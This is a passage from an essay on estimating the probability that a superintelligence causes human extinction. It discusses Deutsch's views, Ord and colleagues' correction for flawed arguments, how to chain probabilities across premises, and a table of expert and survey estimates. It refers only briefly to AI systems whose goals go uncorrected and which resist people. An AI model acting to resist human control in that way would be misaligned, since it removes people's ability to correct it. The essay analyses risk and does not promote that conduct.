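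One of Deutsch's defenders accepted something like this in an online argument about chess. He said that predicting a win for a strong chess program only applies what we already understand about it, and that small amounts of new knowledge in a limited area can be predictable. He added that predictions about writers become less useful the less we know about how they work. That is a reasonable objection to generalising from Stockfish to a superintelligence, whose design nobody has seen.

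Deutsch accepts some forecasts. According to Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he distinguishes prediction, which uses present knowledge, from prophecy, which ignores the knowledge people will gain later. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because a good theory explains it, though even that prediction holds only if nobody learns how to move the planet and decides to do so.

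He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He accepts that people can calculate the probability that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but says no one can estimate it for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. He thinks people should act on the best explanation that has survived criticism. This helps little when two rival explanations have survived, as in the dispute about what goals training produces. Someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence would then have to judge how likely each explanation is to be right, even if they didn't write down a number.

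Deutsch also denies that any mind could have ideas people cannot grasp. In another interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, he says that a brain can run any program given enough time and memory, and that people can use machines to add both. Patel doubts that adding them would be easy. He also asks whether the 21–24% of American adults who score at the lowest level on a literacy survey could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch replies that in principle they could, because what they lack is mostly knowledge and culture.

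Even if Deutsch is right, people may eventually understand a plan without being able to foresee it. The grandmasters who tried AlphaZero's puzzles, for example, did better only after studying its solutions. Deutsch says that some problems would take us longer than the age of the universe. If people added enough hardware to keep up with a superintelligence, they would no longer be less capable than it.

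### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, so the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

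Ord and colleagues were writing about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. But if the reasoning behind that figure had even a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times larger than 10^−40.

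The formula lowers very high estimates in the same way. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone if the argument for catastrophe is sound, that the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and that there would still be a 10% chance of extinction if it isn't. Then

P(X) = 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.72

To get an answer of 0.95 without changing the other two figures, they would have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound.

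The 10% is the hardest number to justify, because it covers dangers that the argument doesn't describe. If it were 50%, the result would be 0.84. People who find a flaw in the case for catastrophe sometimes mistake it for evidence of safety.

Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can go wrong because its background theory is inadequate, its model fits the situation badly, or its calculation contains an error. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Even hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The argument for catastrophe involves little arithmetic, so any mistake is probably in its theory or its model. Its theory of what training does to an AI's goals may be false, or a chess game may be a poor model of a conflict between people and machines.

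Nobody has measured the error rate of arguments like this. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Arguments about unprecedented events can't be checked by experiment and probably fail much more often, so a 30% chance of a serious flaw seems modest.

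A second argument for the same conclusion can restore some confidence. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 9%, and the 0.72 above rises to 0.91. But the usual arguments for catastrophe share assumptions about goals and capability, so a mistake in one is likely to be a mistake in the others.

### Five premises at 90%

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the argument's five premises might expect to be about 90% sure of the conclusion. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is

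0.9^5 = 0.59

The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so it depends on only four of the premises, which gives a probability of 0.66.

This calculation can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5^6 is just under 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly not independent. Surviving the first three would have shown that a candidate was stronger than Silver had assumed, which should have raised his chances in the rest.

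The right method is to estimate each premise's probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. For instance, an AI whose developers failed to correct its goals is more likely to be capable enough to resist people in other ways. If the first premise has a probability of 0.9, and each of the four later ones has a probability of 0.98 given those before it, the probability that all five are true is about 0.83.

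Extinction could also happen if at least one of the five premises is false. For example, a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a plague, which requires no mistake about the AI's goals. If the premises have a 59% chance of all being true, and there is a 10% chance of extinction when at least one is false, the total chance of extinction is about 63%.

An optimist's case can be split into steps too. Suppose ten companies each build a superintelligence and each has a 95% chance of making it safe. If their chances are independent, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. These chances are probably correlated too, since companies copy each other's methods. A forecaster should therefore split both the catastrophe and its absence into steps, and be suspicious if the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

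### Does ignorance favour either side?

Ignorance about a superintelligence doesn't make the chance of disaster 50%, as the lottery comparison showed. Giving every possibility an equal probability doesn't help, because the result depends on the list of possibilities. If the list is "people survive" and "people die", the chance of death is 50%. If the list is "people survive", "a plague kills everyone", "a war kills everyone" and "pollution kills everyone", the chance is 75%, even though the ignorance is the same.

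Doubt about one's own argument moves the estimate towards whatever one would believe without the argument, so it should make confident pessimists and confident optimists less extreme. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity, according to Exame (2026). If he has an argument that extinction is impossible, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and a 10% chance of extinction if it is, the risk is 1%.

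Complete ignorance would not support caution. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if we could know nothing about what comes after superintelligence, we could not tell which present actions would make that future better or worse. Someone who wants to stop AI development because the result is unknowable must still claim to know that stopping would be safer.

Deutsch argues that slowing progress is the more dangerous choice. He says a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for example, would have saved earlier civilisations, and that none perished from having too much science. The historical record is weak evidence here, since none of those civilisations could have built anything smarter than themselves.

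People arguing about the burden of proof often confuse what is probably true with what someone should be allowed to do. A medicines regulator can refuse a new drug without believing it is probably deadly. The company has to show that the drug is safe enough, because the company wants to expose other people to it. By the same reasoning, those who want to build a superintelligence should have to show that the risk is acceptably low. Anyone who says that extinction is 95% likely still has to defend that figure.

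Absolute proof that a superintelligence is safe is too much to demand, as it would be for a drug or an aeroplane. Regulators approve drugs and aeroplanes on evidence that falls short of proof. *Resources for Chapter 12*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raises the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. This objection doesn't show that developers should be free to go ahead without the kind of evidence regulators use.

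The level of risk people should accept from building a superintelligence depends on what they lose by waiting. If a ten-year delay did no harm, even a small chance of extinction would justify it. If AI would cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, a delay would do great harm, though humanity could recover from a delay and not from extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% could therefore agree that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

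### What the stated probabilities mean

Soares thinks people should worry less about the exact odds. He told Exame in 2026 that his book's title should be read like the warning that everyone will die if our bus goes over that cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but it makes sense to stop the bus before discussing the odds. The comparison explains why he sounds so certain even though he leaves room for luck. It also assumes that there is a cliff ahead, which his critics dispute.

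Others do give numbers. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports two, from Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Surveys give lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. AI Impacts included a similar question in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

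| Who | Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | "way above 50%" | People lose control in the next few decades, if an unrestrained race produces billions of superintelligent robots |
| Ord | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment |
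| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | 3% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| Huang | 0 | AI ends humanity |

These numbers disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different events. Tegmark's is the chance of losing control if nobody restrains the race, and people might survive that. Suppose he meant 60%, and that such a race had a 50% chance of happening. The chance of losing control that way would then be 30%, and the chance of extinction would be lower. Ord's figure includes engineered plagues and nuclear war, and he says only that it is the right order of magnitude. Even so, Hubinger's 10% in ten years and the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 can't both be close to the truth.

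The wording of a question also changes the answer. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate. An answer like 5% may be evidence that a researcher takes the danger seriously, but not that they would reject 2% or 15%.

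Nobody can check whether forecasts of human extinction from AI are calibrated, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome. The best available substitute is to check the forecasters' other predictions. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. That is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less, though a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress may still be right about its danger.

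Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, did not give CBS News a probability, but said that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general capabilities. Her claim is about when superintelligence might arrive, and someone could agree with her and still expect its arrival to be disastrous.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Most people can't assess the technical arguments in detail, so they rely partly on others' judgement. Yudkowsky is an obvious person to rely on, because he developed many of the arguments and has probably thought about them longer than anyone else. In 2022 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that his record largely offsets these advantages, and that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

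The critic's most telling example was that Yudkowsky, in his late teens and early twenties, had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. He had founded an organisation and spent years trying to prevent it. Defenders compared the prediction to a silly school essay. The critic replied that Yudkowsky had built his life around the prediction, which few teenagers do with a school essay, and that it closely resembles the one he makes now.

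The critic later admitted choosing the examples because they came to mind first, which makes them a poor sample of Yudkowsky's predictions. Anyone who has made bold claims for thirty years will have made some embarrassing ones. A fair test would need a full list of his predictions with the probabilities he gave at the time, including the Olympiad bet, which counts in his favour.

One respondent argued that people doing original work in a new field will have mixed records, and that those who seem more reliable have often just said less. The respondent agreed that Yudkowsky is often overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Much of the effective altruism movement had come to share his concerns over the previous decade, and the respondent considered this better evidence than any of the critic's examples.

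The critic answered that people in the movement already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was closer to 5% or 99%. Being first to see that an idea is important doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely it is to be true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have seen its importance first because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

They were partly answering different questions, and both had a good case. Yudkowsky's record is a strong reason to study his arguments but only a weak one to adopt his probabilities. If his probability of catastrophe is based only on his own arguments, a listener should lower it to allow for flaws in them, as in the formula from Ord and colleagues. If he has already allowed for flaws, lowering it again would count the same doubt twice.

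Agreement among Yudkowsky's admirers is weaker evidence than it seems. The critic noticed that one of Yudkowsky's essays from that year, which treated everyone's death as almost certain, caused a great stir although it contained hardly any new arguments. Some readers were therefore probably responding to his confidence alone. If ten people give a probability of 90% but nine of them got the figure from the tenth, their agreement should count as only one opinion.
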